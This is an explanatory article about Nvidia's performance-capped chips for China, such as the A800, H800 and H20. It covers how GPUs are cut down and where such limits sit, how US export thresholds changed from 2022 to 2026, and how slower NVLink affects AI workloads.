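# Nvidia's performance-capped chips for China and the attempts to restore their capability

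## How a graphics processor is cut down, and where the limit can sit

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the processors used to train and run AI models. Since 2022, US export rules have restricted the sale to China of processors above certain performance thresholds. Nvidia has responded with capped chips, which are sold with less capability than their design allows so that they fall below a threshold. The A800 and H800, made for data centres, had slower connections to other processors. The H20 had a lower computing rate. The RTX 4090D, a gaming card also used for AI, had fewer working cores. All four share a chip design with a stronger product sold elsewhere, so some of the missing capability may still be present in the hardware. Whether anyone can restore it depends on what Nvidia limited and where in the product it placed the limit.

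### The parts that matter

A graphics processor (GPU) runs many identical blocks at once, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors (SMs). Each SM contains arithmetic units, including a few tensor cores that multiply matrices, the main computation in AI models. NVIDIA (2022) described the full Hopper-generation chip, the GH100, as having 144 SMs with four tensor cores each. The server version of the H100, the best-known product made from this chip, has 132 SMs.

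The peak computing rate is a product of three numbers:

computing rate = number of SMs × operations per SM per clock tick × clock speed

The server H100 has 132 processing units, each of which can perform 4,096 16-bit operations per clock cycle. At 1.83 billion cycles per second, that gives about 990 trillion operations per second. A maker can slow the chip by lowering the number of units, the operations per cycle or the clock speed. A power limit caps the watts a card may draw, and the card lowers its clock speed when it reaches that cap.

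Memory capacity is how much data the memory can hold (80 gigabytes on the H100), and memory bandwidth is how fast the chip can fetch that data (about 3 terabytes per second). NVLink is Nvidia's direct connection between processors. On the H100 it consists of 18 parallel links that together carry 900 gigabytes per second, about seven times what a computer's standard PCIe slot allows.

Training depends on the computing rate and on NVLink, through which many processors must keep exchanging results. The less memory each processor has, the more processors have to share one model. Reading a prompt depends mostly on the computing rate, since the chip can process all the words together. Generating text depends mostly on memory bandwidth, since the chip produces one word at a time and has to fetch the model from memory again for each.

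Some arithmetic shows how lopsided this gets. Take a model of 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, on a single H100, and suppose every parameter takes part in every word. Fetching 70 gigabytes takes about 23 milliseconds. The calculation for one word needs roughly two operations per parameter, and at the chip's peak 8-bit rate of 2,000 trillion operations per second that takes 0.07 milliseconds. For a single user the tensor cores sit idle more than 99% of the time. With a prompt of 2,000 words the balance flips: one fetch can serve all of them, and the calculation takes 140 milliseconds. Halving the computing rate of this chip would double the time it needs for the prompt and hardly touch the speed at which it writes the answer. (Operators who serve many users from each fetch move some way back towards the first case, where computing rate counts.)

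### Why one design becomes several products

Large chips rarely come out of the factory perfect. A Hopper chip has 80 billion transistors, and a single defective one can make the whole chip fail, according to an NVIDIA post about its failure-analysis team. Throwing away every flawed chip would be ruinously expensive, but because the SMs are copies of one another, the maker can switch off the bad ones and sell the chip with the rest working. The industry calls this floorsweeping, which the patent application *Defective Chip Processing Method* (2022) defines as turning off the defective portion and running the remainder as a lesser chip.

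Even the top H100 has some of its SMs disabled. It uses 132 of the 144 in the full design, and the version on an ordinary expansion card uses 114. Because Nvidia specifies 132, it can sell any chip with at least 132 working SMs as a top H100, provided the other parts are good enough.

The same switch also makes cheaper grades out of good chips. *Integrated circuit configuration system and method*, an Nvidia patent filed in 2003 and granted to Van Dyke, Montrym and colleagues (2014), gives examples. In one, a chip ships with two of its four units off "for market segmentation reasons", although all four work. In another, a low-end product has one unit fewer of each of two types. If a chip has a defect in only one type, the factory also switches off a working unit of the other type, so that every chip sold under that name performs alike. Nvidia may not have put all of this into production, but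 it has sold reduced versions of its designs. Fox Business' *Why Is NVIDIA Corporation's Titan X Using a Partially Disabled Chip?* pointed to one design that Nvidia sold complete to professionals, as the Quadro P6000, and slightly reduced to gamers, as the Titan X. The hardware news site TechPowerUp reported that the RTX 4090 has 16,384 of its 18,432 small arithmetic cores active, which works out at 128 of 144 SMs.

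So Nvidia needed no new technique to meet an export cap on cores. It could make a weaker chip for China the same way it already made cheaper chips for other customers.

### Six places for a limit, from the deepest up

The deepest kind of limit is a circuit that is missing from the finished product or has no working connection to the rest of it. The GH100 design has places for six stacks of memory, but the H100 has only five, and software cannot add the sixth. *Defective Chip Processing Method* proposes cutting away the bad part of a chip with a laser, then polishing the edge. Van Dyke and colleagues mention fusing the communication lines that lead to a defective unit. Changing such a limit would require control over the manufacture of the chip or its package, and would in effect produce a different part.

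Fuses are one-time settings, written into the chip at the factory, that disable parts or record which product the chip is. Software cannot override these values later, according to envytools' *PFUSE*, part of a volunteer effort to document Nvidia hardware. On some older Nvidia chips, one of the values is a mask, a row of bits that marks which groups of cores stay off. Fuses have no effect until the chip reads them. Switchbrew's *Fuses*, a hobbyists' page on the Nvidia Tegra chip inside the Nintendo Switch console, describes registers (small storage cells that steer the hardware while it runs) that hold the values read from the fuses. The Tegra also has a mode that bypasses the fuses, but Switchbrew notes that it works only on chips whose "production" fuse the factory has left unburnt. Tegra is a different family from the data-centre GPUs, so the details may differ. In general, since nobody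 can unburn a fuse, defeating one would require control over what happens between the fuse and the circuit it governs, and manufacturers lock that path before they ship the chip.

The level above the fuses consists of registers that signed firmware sets each time the card starts. Firmware is the low-level software on the card, and "signed" means that the chip runs it only if it carries Nvidia's cryptographic signature. Nvidia introduced the requirement with the Maxwell generation in 2014, and Slashdot's *NVIDIA Begins Requiring Signed GPU Firmware Images* reported that it was a setback for volunteers writing an open-source driver. Alexandre Courbot, who writes Linux driver code for these chips, explained that on the later Maxwell chips and their successors, essential firmware cannot reach the privileged registers without the signature.

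The chip checks its firmware in a chain that starts with a boot ROM, a short program hardwired into the chip that nobody can alter after manufacture. In the generation before Hopper, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, the hardware verifies the most trusted firmware, which has access to nearly everything on the chip. That firmware then verifies the less trusted programs and loads them onto the chip's other small controllers. From Hopper on, a dedicated security processor starts as soon as the card has power and finishes its own checks before the computer's driver loads. The driver can give it the location and signature of the next piece of firmware, but the security processor determines whether that firmware runs. To change a limit at this level, someone would need Nvidia's private signing key or a flaw in either the boot ROM or firmware that Nvidia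 has already signed. A flaw in the ROM would be most useful to an attacker, because Nvidia can't alter the ROM in chips already sold.

The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, which describes the Hopper procedure, also describes a way to change a card's configuration without new firmware. The settings, which it calls "knobs", persist across restarts, and its examples include the NVLink configuration. It does not connect any export cap with a knob, but Hopper and its successor Blackwell evidently have some settings that Nvidia built to be changed after sale, with the security processor controlling access to them.

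The card's BIOS is a separate store on the card that holds the programs and tables it needs to start, including clock speeds and power limits. The card also has a device identity, a number that identifies the product to the computer. Identity and capability are only loosely linked. According to envytools' *GPU chips*, two cards with the same chip number support the same features but can differ in installed memory and clock speeds. Rewriting the BIOS is physically much easier than altering a fuse, but on recent cards the store also holds the signed security firmware, which verifies other firmware after a reset, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*. A person would therefore need both control of the store and contents that the chip will accept.

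The driver is the program on the host computer that operates the card. Whoever administers the computer can alter or replace it, so a limit that exists only in the driver is the weakest of the software limits. Nvidia has been moving some of the driver's work from the computer's main processor to firmware that runs on a processor on the GPU. NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware* gives faster access to the hardware as the reason. As a side effect, the chip now checks the signature of the code that performs these tasks, even though the firmware file comes with the driver.

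The last place a limit can sit is the circuit board, which holds the memory chips and power supply. Digital signatures don't prevent someone from replacing soldered parts. Changing the memory would require suitable memory chips, the equipment and skill to mount them, perhaps a different board, and a BIOS that can start the modified card. The graphics chip must also be able to address any extra memory, and designers often make chips that support more than the card ships with. TechPowerUp reported that the RTX 4090's silicon supports up to 24 gigabytes of one type of memory or 48 of another, so the retail card's 24 gigabytes reflect a decision about the product and its board.

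### What "in silicon" leaves open

A cap described as "in silicon" or "at hardware level", and often assumed to be final, can mean either that the restricted part has no connection to the rest of the chip or that it is intact and held back by a stored setting. Floorswept blocks generally remain on the chip. *Defective Chip Processing Method* reports that they still receive voltage and leak current, which is why its method uses a laser.

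Early in 2025 some of Nvidia's RTX 50 gaming cards turned out to have fewer rendering units than advertised. Units switched off at chip level usually cannot be switched back on by a BIOS update, according to heise online's *Nvidia's RTX-5000 partly sold with fewer ROPs than specified*. TechPowerUp (2025) thought that if fuses had disabled the units, even Nvidia was unlikely to be able to restore them in customers' machines. That is a reasonable expectation for a fuse that acts directly on the circuit, but not for every dormant core. In *Some AMD GCN GPU Disabled Stream Processors Unlockable via Software*, btarunr reported that software could re-enable disabled cores on certain chips from Nvidia's rival AMD. On Thor, a newer Nvidia chip, a developer in the forum thread *Does GPC/TPC support Power Gating Switch in the GPU?* changed a mask to compare power use with one group of cores active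 and with three. Two decades earlier, Van Dyke and colleagues had imagined a similar chip that wakes a healthy spare unit when another fails in use, or changes its configuration once the customer has paid for more.

A fuse might only record that a chip is the Chinese model, leaving firmware to read that record and set a rate limit, a setting that makes working hardware run slower than it can. The record would be permanent, but the limit would be only as secure as the firmware that applies it.

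An owner who somehow re-enabled the SMs switched off in a floorswept chip could not be sure that they calculate correctly, because some are probably broken. Removing a rate limit, by contrast, would restore the chip's full speed because all the hardware behind the limit already works.

### Reversal and workaround

A reversal removes the cap, so that the chip itself regains the capability. A workaround gets more useful work from the chip while the cap stays in place. Storing the 70-billion-parameter model in fewer bytes is an example of a workaround. At two bytes per parameter, the model fills 140 gigabytes and needs two H100s. At one byte, it fits on a single card and the chip fetches half as much data for each word, but the card's memory is no larger or faster than before.

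Testing the bare chip on the capped quantity distinguishes a reversal from a workaround. After a reversal, the chip scores higher on that test, whatever program its owner runs next. A workaround helps only the jobs that someone has adapted to it, and owners of uncapped chips can usually adopt it too, so it may do little to close the gap between them. If the cap was on cores, rebuilding a card with twice the memory is a workaround, even though it physically alters the hardware. The card can hold larger models, but its disabled cores are still off.

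## The US export thresholds and how they moved

The United States requires a licence to sell chips above certain thresholds to China, but has not banned them outright. Since October 2022, officials have reviewed most applications for China with a presumption of denial. Chips below the thresholds need no such licence. A speed difference of a few per cent can therefore determine whether Nvidia can ship a chip freely or hardly at all, so Nvidia has reason to cut whichever quantity the rule measures.

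### October 2022: two conditions at once

Nvidia learned of the first limit privately, and at the end of August 2022 it told investors that the US government now required a licence to export the A100, its leading data-centre chip at the time, or the forthcoming H100 to China. Nvidia would also need a licence for any future chip that roughly equalled the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its connections to other chips.

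A public rule followed on October 7. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added an entry for advanced chips, numbered 3A090, to the US list of controlled goods. (The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls.) The entry covered a chip only if it met both of these conditions:

- Its transfer rate to and from other chips was 600 gigabytes per second or more, summed over all inputs and outputs in both directions. Traffic with the chip's working memory did not count.
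- Its computing rate, in trillions of operations per second, came to 4,800 or more when multiplied by the bit length of the operation.

Multiplying by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. A chip that handles 16-bit numbers can usually handle 8-bit numbers twice as fast, so the product comes out the same. In the bureau's example, a chip would reach 4,800 with 600 trillion operations at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts.

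The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992, which is 4% above the computing threshold. Its 8-bit rate of 624 trillion gives the same result. (Nvidia also advertises double these rates for "sparse" matrices, in which half the numbers are zero, but the rule counts only the rates for dense ones.) The A100's NVLink connections carry 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the other threshold. The government evidently based both thresholds on the A100.

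The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so bringing either figure below its threshold exempted a chip. A slight cut in computing rate would have been enough for the A100, whose score falls to about 4,760 with 103 of its 108 active SMs. The H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of about 15,840, and getting that below 4,800 through cores alone would have meant switching off more than two-thirds of them. Slower links worked for both chips and would have worked for any successor, because the 2022 rule set no limit on the computing rate of a chip whose links stayed under 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia took this approach with the A800 and H800, whose links run at 400 gigabytes per second.

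The link condition in the 2022 text applied to chips that "have or are programmable to have" the listed transfer rate, so a limit that a buyer could lift with software would not have exempted a chip. In November 2022, Nvidia used similar wording when it said publicly that the A800 met the government's "clear test for reduced export control and cannot be programmed to exceed it". The entry's technical notes do not define "programmable", which leaves open whether the word would cover a setting that only Nvidia could change, using firmware signed by the company.

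### October 2023: the link test goes, density arrives

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the test. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on November 17 of that year, removed the link condition. In the rule, the bureau explained that it had learned of more chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it already controlled. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around the link condition. The A800 and H800 kept the full computing rate of their parent products, so without that condition both were well over the threshold.

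(The published document is confusing on this point. In one reply to a commenter, the bureau states that it retains the transfer-rate parameter. The revised entry 3A090 contains no such parameter, and the National Law Review also describes it as removed.)

The computing score now received a name, total processing performance (TPP), and a formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all processing units on the chip

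MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. For the A100 the formula gives 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, the same score as before.

The 2023 rule cleared up one ambiguity by counting only the bit length of the inputs to a multiplication. The 2022 rule had used the bit length of the longest input or output of an operation. Tensor cores commonly multiply 16-bit numbers while keeping the running total in 32 bits, so a literal reading of the 2022 rule would have doubled the A100's score.

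Exporters don't have to run a program on a chip to determine its TPP. Under the rule's technical notes, they calculate it from the highest rate theoretically possible, which is assumed to be the highest value the manufacturer claims in its literature. The words "programmable to have" were removed along with the link test, and the notes don't specifically cover a chip whose arithmetic units could run faster if its firmware allowed it. A regulator could argue that the faster rate is such a chip's theoretical maximum, and the manufacturer could argue that it claims only the slower one.

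The second new measure was performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres. The area includes all logic chips in the package made with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors, which modern processors use. The A100 measures 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 / 826, or 6.04. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres and has a density of about 19.5.

The revised entry has two tiers, with two ways into each:

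| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, but less than 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but less than 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but less than 5.92 |

An exporter needs a licence to sell a data-centre chip in the upper tier, and the bureau applies a presumption of denial to sales to China. For a chip in the lower tier, the exporter may instead notify the bureau, which has 25 days to review the sale and can refuse to exempt it from the licence requirement.

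The bureau added a density threshold to stop "technical workarounds", by which it meant buying many small data-centre chips in place of one large one. If a maker divided the A100 into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, on 275 square millimetres. Each would still have the A100's density of 6.04, however, so all three would be in the upper tier. If the maker divided it into four, each chip would have a TPP of 1,248 and would not be covered, because the rule excludes anything below 1,600. The rule therefore made the workaround more awkward but still possible, since a buyer of the smaller chips has to power more boards and manage more links for the same amount of computation.

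The density limits also allow a large chip with much of its arithmetic disabled or slowed to have a higher TPP than a small chip running at full speed. This matters more for capped chips. It happens because density is TPP divided by the whole area of the chip, including any cores that the factory has switched off. Under the thresholds in the table, a data-centre chip of 400 square millimetres has to stay below a TPP of 1,600, because at 1,600 or more its density would be at least 4. At 600 square millimetres the limit is 1,920, the point at which density reaches 3.2. The limit rises to 2,400 at 750 square millimetres and stays there until the area passes 1,500, which is too large for a single chip.

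For a chip the size of the H100, the new ceiling was a TPP just under 2,400, or 150 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which is 15% of the H100's rate. If Nvidia had met it only by switching off cores, about 20 of the H100's 132 SMs would have been left. Nvidia's next data-centre product for China, the H20, has a TPP of 2,368.

The rules treat gaming cards separately. A note to the entry exempts any chip that is not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and has a TPP below 4,800, whatever its density. Above 4,800, the entry also covers gaming chips, though exporters can use the notification procedure for them. Nvidia's RTX 4090 was above the line, and the RTX 4090D, which has fewer cores, was below it. Under the note, the exemption depends partly on how the seller presents the chip, but not on where the buyer eventually installs it. A chip with a TPP of 4,000 and a density of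 7 would be in the upper tier if Nvidia sold it for servers and exempt if Nvidia sold it for games.

### April 2025: the H20 and the quantities nobody had measured

The 2023 formulas use only a chip's arithmetic performance and die area. They don't account for memory or, since the link test was removed, for connections between chips. The H20 had full-speed NVLink and faster memory than the H100, so it was much better at generating text than one would expect from its TPP.

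The government responded on April 9, 2025, again by contacting Nvidia directly. Officials told the company that it now needed a licence to export to China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, according to Nvidia's regulatory filing. Their stated concern was that buyers might use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected to write off up to $5.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments.

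Unlike the thresholds, this demand came with no published formula or number, only a comparison with an existing product. Nvidia could not tell from the wording how much slower the memory would have to be, or whether a chip with full-speed links and slow memory would pass. The H20's TPP was still below every published limit.

The strict form of the restriction lasted about three months. In July 2025 Nvidia said the government had assured it that licences would be granted, and in August President Donald Trump confirmed a deal for the company to give the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China. Chinese authorities then discouraged domestic companies from buying the chip.

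### The H200: permission for an uncut chip

The policy changed much more in late 2025, when Trump announced after a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200, which is not a capped chip, has the same computing rate as the H100 and more and faster memory. Its TPP of about 15,840 is more than three times the upper threshold of the 2023 rule, which was not repealed.

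In January 2026 the bureau wrote the permission into its licensing policy. Officials would now review applications case by case, with no presumption of denial, if the chip's TPP was below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth was below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The government had earlier objected to the H20's memory speed without giving a figure. The H200, with a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, is well below both limits. Nvidia's B200, from the following generation, exceeds both, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second.

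A chip below the older threshold of 2,400 could go to China without a licence, but a chip below the new ceiling of 21,000 still needed one, and the licence came with conditions. An independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and the total computing capacity a maker shipped to China could not exceed half of what it had shipped to American customers of the same product. Routing the chips through the United States also allowed the government to collect a 25% import tariff on them, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

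Few of the available chips reached mainland China. According to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s over a few months in 2026. Around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong by early November because Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology, had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Even the small deliveries were substantial by the standards of capped chips, since 10,000 H200s have the combined TPP of about 67,000 H20s.

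On November 17, 2026, Colette Kress, who ran Nvidia in the days between Jensen Huang's resignation as chief executive and his return, told investors that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". Hopper is the generation that includes the H200. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of these products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, Ya Libnan reported. Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that the company also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast. Harvey Jones, the chair of Nvidia's board, gave no explicit reason for the halt but spoke of a world where "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace" (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

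The halt was Nvidia's own decision. The US government had not withdrawn its permission, and Beijing was already holding back most of the goods.

### November 2026: chips abroad

A Chinese company can use chips outside China by renting computing time over the internet from a data centre in, say, Malaysia. A commenter on the 2022 rule warned of this, and the Bureau of Industry and Security replied in 2023 that it shared the concern and was considering what to do.

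The Bureau of Industry and Security answered three years later with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, two days after Kress's announcement. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), gives the threshold for "significant" as an aggregate TPP of 12 million. At a TPP of 15,840 each, about 760 H100s or H200s would reach that threshold, a modest installation by current standards.

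This threshold is harder to design around than the earlier ones. Operators cannot avoid it by splitting chips among several buildings, because the rule counts data centres together if they share work over a network. They also cannot avoid it by starting with permitted customers and switching later, because the control covers transfers within a country when the use changes. Data centres that already served restricted customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The bureau excluded commercial recommender systems, which select products or posts for users of shops and social media, because it judged that they do not pose the same threat.

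The same rule added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau saw a high risk of diversion, but exempted American companies. It also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and that nobody enforced.

The remote-access control applies to chips already listed under 3A090 and to computers that contain them, so it does not cover capped chips below the 2023 thresholds. It targets remote use of uncapped chips in third countries, which had been an alternative for Chinese developers to buying capped ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the purpose as bringing the treatment of remote access closer to that of physical shipments.

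### Compliance, or defeat of the purpose?

Nvidia has always presented its capped chips as simple compliance, and the history of the rules partly supports that view. After the 2022 rule, several commenters told the Bureau of Industry and Security that the computing score was unclear or hard to calculate and asked for guidance, and one suggested a formula. The bureau responded with what it called "clear, objective criteria". A manufacturer that can work out in advance whether a product is lawful will naturally do so before finishing the design. In reply to a comment about whether companies' internal checks made further controls unnecessary, the bureau said that "compliance programs are designed to follow the rules as they are written". It responded to the A800 and H800 with a new rule and did not penalise Nvidia for selling them under the old one.

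Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, took a harsher line at a defence forum in December 2023. She warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular cut line and it still enabled China to do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". On this view, a threshold is a proxy for what the government cares about, which is the models a buyer can train or run, so a chip that stays below the threshold but keeps that capability defeats the rule's purpose even though it complies.

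Yet Raimondo did not oppose capped chips in principle. Later that month she told Reuters that Nvidia "can, will and should" sell AI chips to China, because most of them would serve commercial uses, and said Huang was asking only to be told the rules. Her two statements are compatible if the cap deprives the buyer of something that matters. The dispute is therefore partly about whether it does, an empirical question whose answer differs from chip to chip.

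There is a strong case that the A800 and H800 defeated the purpose of the 2022 rule. The rule was meant to limit China's ability to develop advanced AI, but the capped chips kept their full arithmetic performance, and within a year the bureau had concluded that chips outside the rule could train models nearly as well as those inside it. A defender of Nvidia can fairly answer that the government itself chose to make link speed a condition of the rule, presumably because it believed slow links would hamper training on many chips at once. If so, the government overestimated how much they would hamper it.

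The H20 is a harder case. Its computing rate was a small fraction of the H100's, which is a serious handicap for training. But the 2023 rule's stated concern was the "development and deployment" of advanced models, and deployment, the everyday running of a finished model, depends heavily on memory bandwidth. The rule's formula measured computing rate, which matters most for development, and left out memory bandwidth. The H20 was therefore limited for development but barely for deployment, which the government targeted in April 2025.

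By that summer, the purpose of the controls had shifted. Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor, defended the renewed H20 sales on television by saying that the United States wanted Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Huang has made a similar case, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News. If the aim is to keep Chinese developers on Nvidia hardware that is a step or two behind, a chip built just below the threshold serves the policy rather than circumventing it. Critics of that aim object that Chinese developers meanwhile use the hardware to train and run their models, whichever company's software they grow used to.

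When the government publishes a threshold, a manufacturer knows exactly how good a chip it may sell, and Nvidia had a product ready for each threshold within months. A vague standard like the one of April 2025 offers no such target, but it also left Nvidia facing a charge of up to $5.5 billion over a chip that had met every published limit when the company designed it.

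## A800 and H800: full computing rate, slower links

Chinese server makers had the A800 on their websites in November 2022, a month after the first rule appeared, and the H800 followed in March 2023. Both chips fell outside that rule solely because their links were slower. The table compares each capped chip with the original version, using figures for the server modules, which share a board with other processors. Nvidia also sells the chips on plug-in cards, some of which have different figures.

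| Server module | A100 | A800 | H100 | H800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit computing rate (trillion operations per second) | 312 | 312 | 990 | 990 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 2,039 | 2,039 | 3,350 | 3,350 |
| NVLink (gigabytes per second) | 600 | 400 | 900 | 400 |
| 64-bit computing rate (trillion operations per second) | 9.7 | 9.7 | 34 | much reduced |

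The A100 figures come from Nvidia's datasheet. The A800 figures come from *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* (Lenovo Press, 2023), a server maker's product guide that lists NVLink speed as "the only difference" between the two. Nvidia's datasheet for a workstation version of the A800 lists 432 tensor cores. At four per SM, that is 108 SMs, the same number as on the A100, so Nvidia did not disable any extra cores for China.

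The H100 figures are NVIDIA's, except that the 16-bit rate is half the one advertised for sparse matrices. The best description of the H800 is *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), by engineers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that trained its models on the chip. The paper lists two differences from the H100: NVLink runs at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900, and 64-bit arithmetic is slower. The table therefore uses the H100's figures for everything else about the H800.

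Nvidia drastically cut the H800's speed at 64-bit arithmetic. A specification sheet from the reseller Integral System lists 24 trillion 64-bit operations per second for the plug-in H100 and 0.8 trillion for the plug-in H800, though both have the same number of cores. The sheet also lists "Fast FP64" (64-bit arithmetic) as "Yes" for the H100 and "No" for the H800. Nvidia appears able to turn this feature on or off for each product, but the sheet doesn't show where it does so.

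Scientists use 64-bit numbers for physical simulations, including those of nuclear weapons, while AI models mostly need 16 bits or fewer, so this cut had almost no effect on AI developers. Entry 3A090 had no separate 64-bit limit, but Reuters' *China's AI industry barely slowed by US chip export rules* (2023) described a ceiling on very precise calculation in another part of the restrictions. That ceiling was intended to hold back military supercomputers, and industry sources considered it effective.

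### 300 or 400 gigabytes per second?

Early press reports put the H800's transfer rate at only 300 gigabytes per second. The figure came from one source in the Chinese chip industry, who told Reuters that Nvidia had cut the rate to about half that of the H100. Tom's Hardware calculated 300 from this, and Data Center Dynamics also reported "around 300GBps". Nvidia declined to give a figure.

The trouble is that the H100 has two link speeds. Its server module runs at 900 gigabytes per second and its plug-in card at 600. Half of 600 is 300, but half of 900 is 450, and 400 would pass for "about half" of that. (With the A100 this confusion could not arise, because its card and its module both run at 600.)

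People who run H800 servers have since settled the module's figure at 400 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. DeepSeek's engineers give that number, and so does *FlexLink* (Shen, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) for the eight-processor H800 server used at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. Zhao and colleagues found that the links can deliver about 160 gigabytes per second in one direction, out of a nominal 200. This rules out the lower figure of 300, which would allow at most 150 each way.

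Neither team tested the plug-in card, so 300 could still be right there. Large training clusters use the modules.

### Twelve links, eighteen links, eight links

In both generations each of the parallel NVLink links carries 50 gigabytes per second, counting both directions, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The totals follow by multiplication:

- A100: 12 × 50 = 600
- H100: 18 × 50 = 900
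- A800 and H800: 8 × 50 = 400

The figure of eight links is a deduction. In a guide to its Fabric Manager software, which it later extended to the capped chips, NVIDIA (2019) tells administrators to set up an A800 server like an A100 server, the "only difference" being the number of NVLinks per processor. It gives similar advice for the H800, but says only that the number "might be different". This suggests that Nvidia reduced the number of links rather than keeping them all and running each one more slowly.

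The PCIe connection to the rest of the computer also counts towards the 2022 rule's limit. It adds 64 gigabytes per second on the A800 and 128 on the H800, for totals of 464 and 528, both below the limit of 600. The server's network cards add nothing to these totals, because their traffic reaches the processor through the same PCIe connection.

Nvidia cut more links than it had to. With ten links, the A800 would have totaled 564 gigabytes per second, which was still legal; an eleventh would have put it over the limit, at 614. The H800 could have had nine links, for a total of 578. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* raised the possibility that Nvidia left the gap so that it could sell a 500-gigabyte-per-second model the next year. The layout of the server board may instead explain the gap. The processors on an H100 board exchange data through four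 switch chips, and eight links divide evenly among four switches, while nine or ten do not. This is a guess, and it fits the A100's board less well because that board has six switches.

### Why the processors wait

A card working alone reads the model from its own memory and does all the arithmetic itself, without using NVLink. On any AI job that fits into 80 gigabytes, an A800 is therefore as fast as an A100, and an H800 is as fast as an H100. The same is true of eight cards that each run a separate copy of a model for different users.

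The links start to matter when several cards share one model. AI models consist of layers that run one after another, each multiplying its input by large matrices. The most demanding way to share the work is to split every layer, which engineers call tensor parallelism. With eight cards it goes like this:

1. Each card holds an eighth of the layer's matrices and multiplies the input by its part.
2. The result on each card is incomplete. To get the true value, the cards have to add their eight partial results together.
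3. The cards pass the partial results around over NVLink until every card has the full sum.
4. Only then can they begin the next multiplication, because its input is that sum.

In the third step, each exchange between GPUs has to wait for the slowest connection involved, and a model goes through many of these exchanges, as Denneman (2026) explains in *Understanding Multi-GPU Topologies Within a Single Host*.

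The effect of the slower links can be roughly estimated from the amount of data the cards exchange. This estimate uses the earlier model of 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each and split over eight cards, with a prompt of 2,000 words. It assumes that the model has 80 layers, that the cards add up their results twice per layer, and that the model represents each word by 8,192 numbers of two bytes. The partial results at each exchange then fill about 33 megabytes. In the common "ring" method, each card sends the next card in the ring an eighth of this data at a time, in 2 × (8 − 1) = 14 steps. Each card therefore sends 14/8 of 33 megabytes, or about 57 megabytes, per exchange, and 9.2 gigabytes over all 160 exchanges.

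The H100's links can carry 450 gigabytes per second in one direction, and the H800's can carry 200. The exchanges take 20 milliseconds on the H100 and 46 on the H800, while the arithmetic takes 35 milliseconds on either. If the cards do no arithmetic during the exchanges, the same prompt takes 56 milliseconds on the H100 and 81 on the H800, which is 46% longer.

That estimate is pessimistic. Real programs don't reach the peak computing rate, so the arithmetic takes longer and the exchanges make up a smaller share of the total time. Good software also keeps the cards calculating while data is in transit, so an exchange that finishes during the calculation adds no time.

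When the model writes an answer for a single user, it handles one word at a time, so each exchange between cards shrinks by a factor of 2,000. The H800's slower links then add about 0.01 milliseconds per word, which is hardly noticeable next to the roughly 5 milliseconds each card spends fetching its share of the model from memory. The cap slows the model most when many words go through it together, as they do in reading long prompts and throughout training.

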